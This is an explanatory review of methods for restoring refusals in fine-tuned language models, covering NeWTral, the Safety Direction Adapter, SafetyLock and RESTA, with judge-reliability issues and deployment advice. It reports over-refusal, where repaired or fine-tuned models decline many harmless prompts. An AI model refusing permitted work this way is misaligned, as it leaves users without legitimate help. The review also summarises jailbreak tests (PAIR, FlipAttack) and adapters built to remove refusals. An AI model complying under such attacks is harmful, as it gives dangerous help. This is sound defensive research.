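The router's training penalises the squared distance from the conservative result and from the safe matrix equally. Suppose a matrix has only one number, and the conservative result is 0.2, the aggressive result is 1.0 and the safe value is 0.8. The penalty is lowest at 0.5, midway between 0.2 and 0.8, so the ideal gate is (0.5 − 0.2) / (1.0 − 0.2) = 0.375. This objective pulls the gate towards the conservative result, and the average gate for each type of matrix was between 0.18 and 0.30.

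The gate also tended to be larger for matrices that needed a larger correction. Across 1,568 matrices from Qwen2.5-7B adapters, the correlation between the two was 0.85, even though the router never receives the safe adapter when it makes a repair. Layer depth had almost no correlation with the gate. But the sample included both A and B matrices, which may need different amounts of correction because they start training from different values. Part of the 0.85 correlation could therefore come from the router simply distinguishing A matrices from B matrices.

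Correcting A and B separately has the same drawback as mixing factors in a merge, because the result can depend on how training happened to split the update between the two matrices. Arazzi and colleagues multiply the matrices before measuring cosines, which avoids this ambiguity, but their repair never uses the product.

### How the aggressive translator makes adapters alike

The aggressive translator adds refusals mostly by replacing every adapter with nearly the same one. The mean cosine similarity between its outputs for different domains was 0.909, compared with 0.085 for the genuine safe adapters and 0.083 for the conservative translator's outputs.

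Its training objective can explain this. Suppose the safe medical adapter is (1, 0.5) and the safe legal adapter is (−1, 0.5), where the first number holds domain knowledge and the second controls refusals. If a network can't determine which one to produce, it minimises its squared error by predicting their average, (0, 0.5), which keeps the refusals but erases the domain knowledge of both.

The repaired models lost skill in a similar way. With the aggressive translator alone, accuracy on harmless domain questions fell by an average of 23.0 percentage points, and by 43.3 points on Mistral-7B. Arazzi and colleagues read some of the answers and found that the models now answered in the style of a general assistant instead of an expert. They attribute the lost accuracy mainly to the models refusing harmless questions.

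This failure is also relevant to the dispute about shared directions. Nearly the same adapter lowered attack success across eight domains, so refusals don't need different weights in each domain. The corrections can still differ, because adapters with different starting weights have to change in different directions to reach the same final weights.

The conservative translator gives another reason for caution about the 0.028 figure. Its changes were 0.23 times as large as the full correction and had a cosine of 0.10 with it, so they moved the adapter about 0.23 × 0.10 = 2.3% of the way along the full correction. Yet on Gemma-2-9B they reduced the attack success rate from 68.3% to 14.2%. Most of the difference between an unsafe adapter and its safe counterpart is apparently unnecessary for refusal, so a low cosine between two such differences is weak evidence that the parts needed for refusal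 also differ.

### Results on seven models

Arazzi and colleagues tested the held-out adapters on harmful questions from each adapter's own domain and on general harmful requests. They scored the answers in three ways: with Llama Guard 3, with a classifier called SecureBreak and by searching for refusal phrases. The table gives the average of the three attack success rates.

| Model | Unsafe adapter | Trained with safety data | Conservative only | Aggressive only | NeWTral |
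|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.6% | 0.3% | 21.6% | 22.2% | 7.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.4% | 0.4% | 35.8% | 14.2% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 7.1% | 32.5% | 9.9% | 16.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68.3% | 0.3% | 14.2% | 22.0% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 68.9% | 0.1% | 16.2% | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.3% | 0.2% | 45.0% | 5.3% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63.6% | 1.4% | 43.7% | 6.3% | 22.9% |
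| Average | 69.8% | 1.4% | 29.9% | 13.2% | 13.3% |

On average, NeWTral was about as safe as the aggressive translator alone and did far less damage to domain skills. The paper reports 88% "knowledge retention", a measure of how closely the repaired model's answers resemble the unrepaired model's. This isn't the share of knowledge that survives, since the aggressive translator scored 67% while losing 23 points of accuracy. Accuracy, which is easier to interpret, fell by 3.7 points with NeWTral and by 2.8 points when training included safety data. The test had only 160 questions, so the difference between the two methods could be chance.

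On four of the seven models, the blend was safer than either translator alone. The paper doesn't explain this surprising result, but it is possible because averaging two sets of weights doesn't average the models' behaviour. The blend did much worse on the two largest models, where more than a fifth of attacks still succeeded.

The judges also gave different results for Qwen2.5-7B. When the model used adapters trained on safety data, Llama Guard flagged 19.1% of its answers, but the phrase search counted only 0.8% as non-refusals, so Llama Guard must have flagged many answers that contained a refusal. Llama Guard's rate of 22.2% for NeWTral on the same model may be too high for the same reason.

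All seven models were pre-trained versions that had never learned to refuse. NeWTral therefore added refusals from scratch, which is harder than restoring refusals that a task adapter had weakened. The results also don't show how well the method would work on an instruct model, which would need its own translators because they fit only the model they were trained for.

NeWTral also worked on domains outside its training data. When the researchers left academic, biomedical or chemistry adapters out of training and tested on the missing domain, attack success rates as judged by Llama Guard were only 0.7 to 6.7 points higher than with full training. This doesn't fit well with the claim that corrections for different domains are almost unrelated, because a network could hardly learn to repair a chemistry adapter from seven unrelated examples. The corrections probably share a pattern that cosine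 similarity doesn't capture, perhaps because every safe adapter learned from the same safety dataset.

### Comparison with the older repairs

Arazzi and colleagues also compared NeWTral with seven other methods. One adds a safety penalty to the training objective. Another penalises drift from the pre-trained model, which does little for safety because that model never learned to refuse. The adapters started with attack success rates of 71.39% for pre-trained models and 54.14% for instruct models. These figures seem to cover only the four smaller models, since their results average exactly 71.39%. "Similarity" is the paper's knowledge-retention score.

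| Method | Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Relative reduction | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data mixing | pre-trained | 71.39% | 2.00% | 97.2% | 88.22 |
| Safety penalty | pre-trained | 71.39% | 5.96% | 91.7% | 90.31 |
| NeWTral | pre-trained | 71.39% | 10.46% | 85.4% | 87.35 |
| CSULoRA | instruct | 54.14% | 43.63% | 19.4% | 68.02 |
| SPLoRA | instruct | 54.14% | 46.78% | 13.6% | 73.18 |
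| Safe LoRA | pre-trained | 71.39% | 53.71% | 24.8% | 65.59 |
| SaLoRA | instruct | 54.14% | 54.48% | −0.6% | 64.95 |
| Drift penalty | pre-trained | 71.39% | 71.17% | 0.3% | 89.35 |

Data mixing was the safest method and preserved the adapters' answers slightly better than NeWTral did. NeWTral could hardly have beaten it, because it was trained to imitate the adapters that data mixing produced. But NeWTral doesn't need the original training data, which data mixing requires.

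The comparison with the other post-hoc repairs is much less even, because the setting suits NeWTral and the other methods weren't designed for it. Safe LoRA was at the greatest disadvantage because it can only remove parts of an adapter. Even removing the whole adapter from a pre-trained model would leave a model that had never learned to refuse. The reference given to Safe LoRA was also the safe adapter for the same domain, although anyone who had that adapter could use it directly.

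SPLoRA, CSULoRA and SaLoRA ran on instruct models, as their designers intended, so their poor results are more informative. Still, CSULoRA stopped nearly all harmful answers in its own tests but fewer than a fifth here. The adapters here had rank 32 and trained for up to 500 passes over the data, which may have moved the weights further than the older methods can handle. Arazzi and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups' absolute rates aren't directly comparable, so they also report relative reductions. A fairer test would train NeWTral's translators for the same instruct models.

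Their main claim is that a fixed correction can't repair every adapter, but the table also lacks the most direct test of this, which would be to add the average correction to each adapter, much as RESTA does with its safety vector. They do test a more restricted translator that compresses every matrix to 128 numbers. It changed the adapters about as much as the conservative translator did and preserved their answers equally well, but Llama Guard's rate was 51.5%, compared with 25.3% for the conservative translator. This suggests that a flexible correction helps, though a restricted network isn't the same as a well-made safety vector.

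NeWTral isn't especially fast either. Repairing one Qwen2.5-7B adapter took 565 seconds, compared with 540 seconds to train a SaLoRA adapter and 1,033 seconds to train one with the safety penalty. The publisher of the translators must also train about 160 adapters for each base model before anyone can use the method. NeWTral's main advantage is that the person making the repair needs no training data.

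### Adapters from a public hub

The researchers also downloaded 14 adapters made by other people from Hugging Face and gave the models 1,000 harmful prompts in total. The share of coherent, harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 34.9%, a 29% reduction, compared with an 81% fall in attack success on the researchers' own adapters.

Twelve of the 14 adapters improved, some by a lot. One, published to give risky financial advice, went from 63% harmful answers to 16%. The other two adapters got worse, by 4 and 6 percentage points. Across the whole set, 207 answers changed from harmful to safe, but 61 changed from safe to harmful.

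The models' safety gains didn't come from empty or incoherent answers, which made up 2.7% of the total before the repair and 2.8% after it. On 264 harmless questions, this share stayed at 6.1%, and the answers became slightly longer. But the researchers didn't test harmless questions that sound dangerous, which are most likely to reveal over-refusal.

Five of the 14 adapters were designed to remove refusals from instruct models, but the researchers tested them on pre-trained ones. Those five results show whether NeWTral can process weights from an unfamiliar source, but not whether it would repair the adapters on the models they were made for.

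A NeWTral translator accepts only the matrix shapes in its training data, all of which came from rank-32 adapters. An adapter of another rank passes through unchanged unless it is converted first. Arazzi and colleagues convert such an adapter by multiplying B by A, finding the 32 strongest directions of the product and writing them as new A and B matrices. For an adapter above rank 32, this discards the weaker directions, which may include some of what the adapter learned.

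They could test the conversion on only one adapter, which had rank 64. Its rate of harmful answers fell by 20 percentage points, whereas without conversion NeWTral would have had no effect. The two adapters that got worse both had many matrices that no translator could handle. Anyone using NeWTral should therefore check how much of an adapter it changed, because a run can finish normally and leave much of the adapter unrepaired.

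### Automated jailbreak tests

The last tests used two automated attacks. PAIR keeps rewording a request to try to make the model comply, and FlipAttack disguises the request's text. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the seven models, according to two of the judges.

| Prompts | Llama Guard, before and after | SecureBreak, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful questions | 67.1% → 12.2% | 55.3% → 11.5% |
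| PAIR | 71.8% → 27.9% | 54.3% → 36.2% |
| FlipAttack | 88.9% → 32.7% | 57.0% → 29.0% |

NeWTral offered some protection against attacks that hadn't appeared in its training, but much less than against plain questions. The success rate of PAIR attacks fell by about three-fifths according to Llama Guard but only a third according to SecureBreak, so the result depends heavily on the judge. The successful PAIR attacks were concentrated in domains where expert knowledge would make a harmful answer most dangerous, so the average may understate the risk for a medical or chemistry adapter.

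Arazzi and colleagues also measured how far the repair shifted the models' hidden states along a direction associated with refusal. The shift was 36.7 for plain harmful prompts, 17.1 for disguised ones and 6.1 for harmless domain questions. The repair affected harmful prompts more than harmless ones, but its effect was only about half as strong when an attacker disguised the request. The researchers recommend keeping a separate defence that acts while the model is answering. None of these tests covers a publisher who has the translators and can defeat the repair by optimising an adapter against them.

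## Safety Direction Adapter: one patch for many public models

NeWTral computes a separate correction for each adapter. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Chansu Han and Takeshi Takahashi of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology instead compute one patch from an instruct model and add it, unchanged, to many models that other people have fine-tuned from the same base.

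Such a patch would be useful because one released model can have many descendants. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found fine-tuning family trees that vary widely in size and structure. They also found that model cards, where publishers describe their models, tend to get shorter and more standardised with each generation. Someone who downloads a distant descendant may therefore learn little about how its publisher trained it.

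### Computing the patch

To make the Safety Direction Adapter (SDA), Han and Takahashi run about 4,000 harmful prompts and 2,000 harmless ones through the instruct model. For each prompt, they record the hidden state in every layer just before the reply begins. Each layer's safety direction v is the average state for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones, scaled to length 1.

For a weight matrix W, the patch is

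ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

The row of numbers vᵀW determines how far the matrix's output moves along v for a given input. Multiplying by v turns that amount back into a change in the output, and λ scales that change. Han and Takahashi patch the two matrices in each layer that write to the hidden state, one in the attention block and one in the feed-forward block. They use λ = 0.2 for models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and 0.4 for larger ones.

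Suppose v is (1, 0), and a matrix in the instruct model outputs (0.5, 2.0) for a harmful prompt and (0.05, 2.0) for a harmless one. With λ = 0.2, the patch adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to the first number for the harmful prompt, but only 0.01 for the harmless one. If fine-tuning has lowered the harmful prompt's first number to 0.3, the patch raises it to 0.4, which recovers half of the loss. The second number doesn't change. (This assumes that the stored patch uses the instruct model's W, as the paper implies by computing ΔW before anyone picks a fine-tuned model.)

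The change splits exactly into the two matrices of a LoRA adapter:

B = √λ v and A = √λ (vᵀW)

B is a single column and A is a single row, so the adapter has rank 1. For a 2048 × 2048 matrix, the file holds 4,096 numbers instead of about 4.2 million. SDA is a weight edit because the repairer computes the change without training. It is also a removable safety adapter because PEFT can load the file alongside any model with matching matrices and unload it later. Unlike most safety vectors, the change can be stored as an adapter without losing information.

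Computing the directions for a small model takes one to two minutes on an Nvidia V100 processor. Because safety patches can be misused, Han and Takahashi plan a staged release with a misuse review.

### Auditing public models

In January 2026, Han and Takahashi searched Hugging Face for derivatives of four popular models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and found 2,688. A keyword filter reduced these to 1,298. They then used a language model to check whether each model card documented the task, training method, dataset and any safety measures. Only 147 cards documented safety measures. They hand-picked a varied set from the better-documented models, consisting of eight derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B and four of Qwen3-1.7B. They later added four derivatives each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B.

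The sample favours well-documented models and deliberately includes some whose publishers set out to remove refusals, so its averages don't estimate the typical damage on Hugging Face. One of the eight Llama "fine-tunes" is the pre-trained model itself. Most of the small models come from full fine-tuning. Only three of their twelve publishers report using LoRA or a similar adapter, compared with six of eight for the larger models.

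Each model receives four scores from 0 to 100, based on 15 test sets, and higher is better. The safety score is 100 minus the attack success rate for general misuse, and the cyber score is 100 minus the rate for hacking-related misuse. The acceptance score, which the paper labels "excess", is the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answers, so it falls when over-refusal rises. The general score is the average accuracy on MMLU and BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The overall score is the plain average of all four.

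The table shows how far the fine-tuned models' average scores differ from those of their instruct models, in points.

| Fine-tuned models | Safety | Cyber | Acceptance | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (8) | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 | −4.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (4) | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 | −7.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (4) | +1.4 | −8.4 | −3.8 | −13.4 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (4) | −2.3 | +0.1 | −3.5 | −8.5 | −3.6 |

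The small Llama models lost 4.9 points of safety on average, but two of them account for most of the loss. Compared with the instruct model, the pre-trained model scored 17.5 points lower and a model called Aegis scored 14.2 points lower. The other six lost an average of only 1.3 points. Aegis is unusual because its publisher trained it on a content-safety dataset. Its replies suggest that it had partly stopped answering questions. When asked for the birthday of the cartoon character Pikachu, it asked how many days remained until the next full moon.

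The Qwen3-1.7B models mainly became over-cautious. All four answered fewer harmless prompts than the instruct model. The most extreme one, trained to use software tools, gained 18.5 points of safety and lost 29.7 points of acceptance. A test with only harmful prompts would have shown a large improvement.

The starting scores are also strange. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct refused about 73% of the harmless prompts before fine-tuning. Every model in the audit received the same system prompt, with an instruction to refuse unsafe requests, which may have made the models more cautious than in ordinary use. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct also had a general score of only 16.9, although guessing would get about 25% on MMLU. Han and Takahashi acknowledge that this score is a weak measure of what such small models can do.

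### SafetyLock: the same push for every prompt

Han and Takahashi compare SDA with RESTA, which adds a safety vector to the weights, and with SafetyLock, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety*, built SafetyLock from pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same question. They ran the pairs through the instruct model and trained a simple classifier on the output of each attention head, one of the small units in an attention block. They kept the heads whose outputs best separated safe answers from unsafe ones (24 for Llama-3-8B). For each of these heads, the average difference between its outputs on the two kinds of answer gives a direction θ.

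While a fine-tuned model generates text, SafetyLock changes each selected head's output to

head output + ασθ

where σ measures how much the head's output normally varies along θ, and α sets the strength. An operator can also write the added term permanently into the model's biases, the constants that a layer adds to its output, which turns SafetyLock into a weight edit.

In the original tests, SafetyLock lowered the attack success rate of a Llama-3-8B model trained on Alpaca from 42.9% to 0.2%. The model gave normal responses to 98.1% of 500 ordinary Alpaca instructions, down from 99.4%. But few of those instructions would sound dangerous, so the test could easily have missed over-refusal.

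SafetyLock adds the same vector for every prompt, while SDA's change depends on how strongly a layer already responds along v. In the earlier example, adding a constant 0.1 would raise the harmful prompt's first number from 0.3 to 0.4, as SDA does. But it would also raise the harmless prompt's number from 0.05 to 0.15, whereas SDA would raise it only to 0.06. A constant vector large enough to restore refusals may therefore also make the model refuse harmless requests.

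### Comparing the three repairs

Han and Takahashi applied all three repairs to the eight small Llama models and evaluated them with the same prompts and judges. Each cell gives the average score and its change from the unrepaired models.

| Score | No repair | SDA | RESTA | SafetyLock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 50.9 | 59.3 (+8.5) | 56.7 (+5.9) | 56.6 (+5.8) |
| Cyber | 56.1 | 59.1 (+2.9) | 58.4 (+2.2) | 60.7 (+4.6) |
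| Acceptance | 30.0 | 27.9 (−2.1) | 31.6 (+1.6) | 16.2 (−13.8) |
| General | 7.3 | 7.3 (0.0) | 6.8 (−0.5) | 1.1 (−6.2) |
| Overall | 36.1 | 38.4 (+2.3) | 38.4 (+2.3) | 33.6 (−2.4) |

SDA improved safety the most and raised the average above the instruct model's 55.8. RESTA improved safety less but was the only repair that also reduced over-refusal. The two have the same overall score because the average weights safety and acceptance equally. An operator who cares more about one of these would not consider the two repairs equal.

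SafetyLock improved safety about as much as RESTA, but the models then refused nearly 84% of the harmless prompts, up from 70%. Han and Takahashi set the strength, α, to 6, which may have been too high for such small models. Zhu and colleagues found that values between 4 and 6 worked best on models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and that harmful answers increased again at higher values.

SDA also had an advantage in the prompts it used. Han and Takahashi computed the safety directions from about 60% of each test set and scored the models on the remaining 40%, while SafetyLock and RESTA used the data their own developers had released. SDA's 2.6-point safety lead over RESTA might shrink on prompts from unrelated sources.

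Patches that don't use a safety direction can also cause over-refusal. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that Safe LoRA, which projects the adapter's update, reduced harmful answers from a Llama model but made it refuse more harmless requests.

### Models that got worse

The average gain of 2.3 points hides large differences between the eight Llama models. The table gives changes in the overall score.

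| Model | Purpose | Change from fine-tuning | Change from SDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | pre-trained model | −15.5 | +6.1 |
| Aegis | safe conversation | −14.3 | +6.5 |
| APIGen | calling software functions | −3.9 | +4.1 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | calling software functions | −3.8 | +5.7 |
| Abliterated | removal of refusals | −1.3 | +1.1 |
| code-instruct | programming | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| Vikhr | step-by-step reasoning | +3.0 | −1.8 |
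| CyberXP | assessing cyber threats | +3.7 | −1.1 |

The four most damaged models gained the most from SDA, and the three that got worse had lost little or no safety in fine-tuning. If this pattern held in general, an operator could patch the badly damaged models and leave the rest alone. The pattern also appears among the Llama-3.1-8B models but not among the Qwen ones. Part of it may be a statistical artefact, because a model that scores too low by chance before the repair will seem both more damaged by fine-tuning and more improved by the patch.

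The similarity between a fine-tuned model's refusal direction and the instruct model's didn't predict whether SDA would help. Han and Takahashi measured this for each fine-tuned model, and among the small Llama models the cosine similarity ranged from 0.18 to 1.00. Aegis had the lowest similarity and gained 6.5 points, while Vikhr had a similarity of 0.98 and lost 1.8. Fine-tuning therefore sometimes turned the direction a long way, whereas SafetyLock relies on safety directions staying nearly the same. Zhu and colleagues support that assumption with measurements from a single attention head.

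### Other families and larger models

SDA's effects on the other three families were mixed.

| Fine-tuned models | Safety | Cyber | Acceptance | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (4) | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (4) | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (4) | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

Fine-tuning left the average safety of the Qwen3-1.7B models intact but made them refuse far more harmless requests. SDA made those refusals slightly more common. The overall score still rose because SDA improved the scores for safety and cyber misuse.

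The larger models benefited less overall. Five of the eight gained almost nothing or got worse. At 27 billion parameters, the loss in acceptance was larger than the gain in safety. These tests used a strength of 0.4 instead of the 0.2 used for the small models, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from model size. The patch also only partly fit one of the 27-billion-parameter models, because the model's publisher had pruned it and some matrices no longer had the right shape.

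### The harmless prompts shape the direction

The direction v depends on the harmless prompts as much as on the harmful ones. For the main version of SDA, Han and Takahashi took the harmless prompts from the over-refusal and general-ability test sets. They then repeated the test on two models that had done badly, using ordinary Alpaca instructions as the harmless prompts instead. The table shows the changes each version produced.

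| Model and harmless prompts | Safety | Cyber | Acceptance | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vikhr, test sets | +0.5 | −2.4 | −4.8 | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| Vikhr, Alpaca | +1.1 | −0.3 | +1.2 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| hh_harmful (Qwen3-1.7B), test sets | +4.6 | +1.4 | −4.2 | −0.9 | +0.2 |
| hh_harmful (Qwen3-1.7B), Alpaca | +1.6 | +3.2 | +4.5 | +1.8 | +2.8 |

For example, suppose the first number in a hidden state represents danger and the second represents something that exam questions use. Harmful prompts average (3, 1) and exam questions average (0, 4), so subtracting the exam average from the harmful one gives the direction (3, −3). At λ = 0.2, a patch based on this direction changes an exam question's output from (0, 4) to (−0.4, 4.4). If Alpaca instructions average (0, 1), subtracting their average instead gives (3, 0), and a patch based on that direction does not change the exam question's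 output.

The result is still surprising, because one might expect comparing harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones to isolate real danger better. It also comes from only two models, both chosen because the original patch had side effects on them. Han and Takahashi would need to run the Alpaca version on all the models to show that it is better in general.

The results also depend on how the patch is applied. Another version, tested on the same sets, put a single direction in every layer at λ = 1. It raised the Qwen3-1.7B models' cyber score by 26.8 points but lowered their acceptance score from 26.3 to 4.6, meaning they refused more than 95% of the harmless prompts. Their overall score still rose by 1.1 points.

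### Three judges that rarely agree

Qwen3.5-27B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B each labelled every response, and the majority label determined the score. All three gave the same label to only 22.4% of the 275,966 responses from models with SDA.

That is very low, since each test has only two possible labels, such as "refusal" and "accept", and three judges choosing at random would all agree 25% of the time. Agreement below that level suggests that the judges applied different standards, because occasional mistakes would not lower it that much. For many of the tests, they saw the response without the request, which probably made unclear replies harder to label.

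The choice of judge can reverse the main result. This table shows the average change in safety score after SDA, according to the majority of judges and each judge alone.

| Fine-tuned models | Majority | Qwen judge | Llama judge | Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +8.5 | +12.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +3.5 | −3.0 | +2.0 | −22.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.3 | +0.3 | −3.8 | +2.5 |
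| Qwen3.5-27B | +5.6 | +1.2 | +7.0 | +4.3 |

For the small Llama models, two of the three judges found no safety gain. The majority vote could still show a large gain because the Llama and Gemma judges agreed on only 49% of all responses, and the Qwen judge usually decided the rest. The single-judge figures also leave out two of the eight Llama models and one of the four Qwen3-1.7B models, because their stored votes didn't match the published scores closely enough. Leaving them out may explain part of the gap between the single-judge and majority results, but the mismatch also casts some doubt on the published scores.

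Some of the labels are plainly wrong. One 27-billion-parameter model answered a harmful request with a string of punctuation and numbers, and the majority counted this as a successful attack. In another case, the label changed after the patch even though both replies opened with the same words.

Han and Takahashi also had a fourth model label a small sample. It agreed with the majority on 95% of MMLU answers and 79% of responses to HarmBench, but on only 68% of responses in one over-refusal test and 53% in one cyber test, which makes the cyber scores especially doubtful.

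Other studies have found similar problems, though usually less severe ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports that its safety judges were only moderately correlated. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tested a prompting method for making medical models safer. One judge found that it reduced unsafe answers by 24.7 points, and another by 13.1. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), language models are better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

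The safety of small models' responses may be particularly hard to judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that a harmfulness classifier and a refusal classifier agreed more closely on larger models' responses, perhaps because smaller models write less coherently. The comparison of SDA, RESTA and SafetyLock used only models with about 1 billion parameters.

The judges are too unreliable for a 2.6-point difference to establish that SDA is safer than RESTA. The evidence against SafetyLock at this strength is stronger. Its loss in acceptance was much larger than any other change in that comparison, and its general score fell almost to zero on questions with known answers, where the judges are most reliable.

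The evidence that SDA increases over-refusal is more consistent than the evidence that it improves safety. The judges' majority vote showed lower acceptance in all four families, as did 10 of the 12 single-judge results. Only 7 of the 12 single-judge results on safety showed a gain.

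## Choosing and testing a repair before deployment

Deployers can't rely on any published ranking to choose a repair. SaLoRA was safer than Safe LoRA in some laboratories' tests but did worse than every other method in another laboratory's. In their lifecycle survey, Li and colleagues found that a defence's effectiveness depends on both the model's architecture and how well aligned the model already is. Deployers therefore have to narrow the choice to the repairs they can apply with the files they have, then test those on their own model.

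Suppose a company wants to answer patients' questions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a rank-16 medical adapter. It should first measure the model's safety with the unrepaired adapter, because some adapters hardly weaken refusals and the Safety Direction Adapter (SDA) made several undamaged models worse.

### What the company has to work with

If the adapter has done damage, the possible repairs depend on which data, weights and software the company controls. The computing times below come from the original papers, which used different models and processors, so they are only a rough guide.

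| The company has | Possible repairs | Data needed | Computation | Delay per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training data | data mixing, SaLoRA, GuardSpace | task data and safety examples or harmful prompts | a new training run | none after merging |
| The adapter and an aligned and unaligned model | Safe LoRA, SPLoRA, CSULoRA, SafeMERGE | none, or 100 to 2,500 safety examples for SafeMERGE | matrix calculations, plus a safety adapter for SafeMERGE | none after merging |
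| Only a downloaded adapter and the model it runs on | a safety adapter, RESTA, SDA, S3LoRA, NeWTral | from none to several thousand prompts | from minutes to a short training run | none after merging |
| Only a merged checkpoint | RESTA, LSSF, SDA, a newly trained safety adapter | from about 100 to several thousand prompts | from minutes to a training run | none after merging |
| Control of the serving software | CLEAR, HyperSafe, Apple's modules | 50 task prompts if a HyperSafe network exists, otherwise large training sets | training the gate | about 5% for Apple's classifier, not measured for the others |

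If the company trained the adapter itself, it should probably retrain it with safety examples mixed in, because data mixing beat every post-hoc repair in the NeWTral comparison. Adding 500 safety examples to 10,000 medical ones of similar length would make training about 5% longer. Nobody has established the best proportion, so the company could train versions with 100, 500 and 1,000 safety examples and compare them. Some of the added examples should be harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how much paracetamol is too much for a toddler. If harmful examples may have got into the training data, GuardSpace is a better candidate than SaLoRA, which gave little protection against them.

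A company that has only the finished adapter can still use Safe LoRA or CSULoRA, because Meta released both the pre-trained and the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B. Each version takes about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. The calculation is quick, and most of the work is testing, since trying five Safe LoRA thresholds on 1,000 prompts means generating and judging 5,000 replies. CSULoRA has no threshold to tune, but it did much worse in the NeWTral comparison than in its own paper. If neither method works, the company can train a safety adapter and try SafeMERGE.

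The company should first check the adapter's configuration file, which normally names the model the adapter was trained on. If that model is the pre-trained version, trimming the adapter won't create refusals.

If a developer releases only an instruct model, the company has no reference pair. S3LoRA requires only the adapter, but its score contains no information about safety. The evidence is better for training a safety adapter on the instruct model and combining it with the medical adapter. In Ham and colleagues' test on contaminated data, plain averaging removed most of the harm with little loss of accuracy. SDA avoids training, but it barely improved average safety on Llama models of this size. RESTA requires a safety vector, so the company must find one or make a harmful copy of its model and keep that copy secure. NeWTral is an option only if someone has published translators for the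 same model.

With a merged checkpoint, the company may be able to recover the adapter. If it knows the original model, it can subtract the weights:

D = W_checkpoint − W_instruct

A merged rank-16 adapter leaves a difference D of rank 16 at most, apart from rounding. A singular value decomposition of D should show up to 16 large values followed by a sharp drop, and the company can write those directions as new B and A matrices. It can then use the same repairs as someone who downloaded the adapter. This won't work if the publisher changed every weight freely, and heavy quantisation could hide the drop. In those cases, the company can apply RESTA or SDA to the whole model, or train a safety adapter on the checkpoint, as Xue and Mirzasoleiman did with a finished reasoning model. The safety adapter requires a training run for every checkpoint.

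A company that controls the serving software can also add a gate. A gate can miss harmful requests, so it makes most sense as an addition to a repaired model. It can also help when the company isn't allowed to alter the weights.

### Loading an adapter or merging it

The company must also decide whether to keep the repaired adapter separate or merge it into the model. According to Hugging Face's LoRA guide, one merging function in PEFT discards the adapter's weights afterwards, while another keeps them so that the user can reverse the merge. Hugging Face recommends merging to avoid the delay from a separate adapter. The delay can be substantial when the adapter changes the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each word.

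| | Separate adapter | Merged model |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | switch it off or load an older one | reverse the merge if the adapter was kept, or reload the original model |
| Several adapters | all share one original model | each needs a full copy |
| Choice for each request | yes | only by sending requests to different models |
| Rank limit | set by the server | none |
| Quantised model | the adapter keeps its own precision | rounding may alter the repair, and some formats don't allow merging |

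Three merged versions of the company's model would need about 48 gigabytes, while three adapters could share one 16-gigabyte model. PEFT can also use different adapters for different prompts in the same batch. An older version of the guide warns that this slows the model down when a batch uses many adapters and doesn't work after a permanent merge.

For a public service, the company would more likely use dedicated serving software such as vLLM. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* explains that each request can name an adapter as if it were a separate model, and the server can process requests for several adapters and the original model in parallel. This makes rollback easy, but an unrepaired adapter left on the server stays available to anyone allowed to name it, so the company should remove it or restrict which names users can request.

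vLLM currently allows only one adapter per prompt. A user can't simply ask for the medical adapter and a safety adapter together, so the company has to combine them first. Concatenating a rank-16 medical adapter with a rank-8 safety adapter gives an exact sum of rank 24. The server's rank limit must be at least as high as the adapter's rank, as NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters* also notes. A limit of 32 would be enough here, while a much higher one would waste memory.

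Another setting restricts which of the model's matrices can use an adapter. If the company allows adapters only on the attention matrices, a safety correction stored in adapters on the feed-forward blocks will have no effect. The company should therefore test the model through the server it will use in deployment, with the final settings.

vLLM can load adapters while it is running, but its documentation warns against using this feature in production except in an isolated, fully trusted environment. It can also replace an adapter's weights without changing its name. A log that records only "medical-v1" therefore can't prove which weights produced an answer, so the company should record a checksum of the file as well.

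### Rounding when merging into a quantised model

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Suppose a quantised matrix can store only multiples of 0.1, and one of its weights is 0.3. A safety correction of 0.04 should raise the weight to 0.34, but merging the correction into the matrix rounds the weight back to 0.3. A correction of 0.06 should give 0.36, which rounds up to 0.4, a larger change than intended. Real formats use more complicated grids, but rounding can distort small corrections in the same way. A separate adapter avoids this problem because the server adds the adapter's contribution at higher precision.

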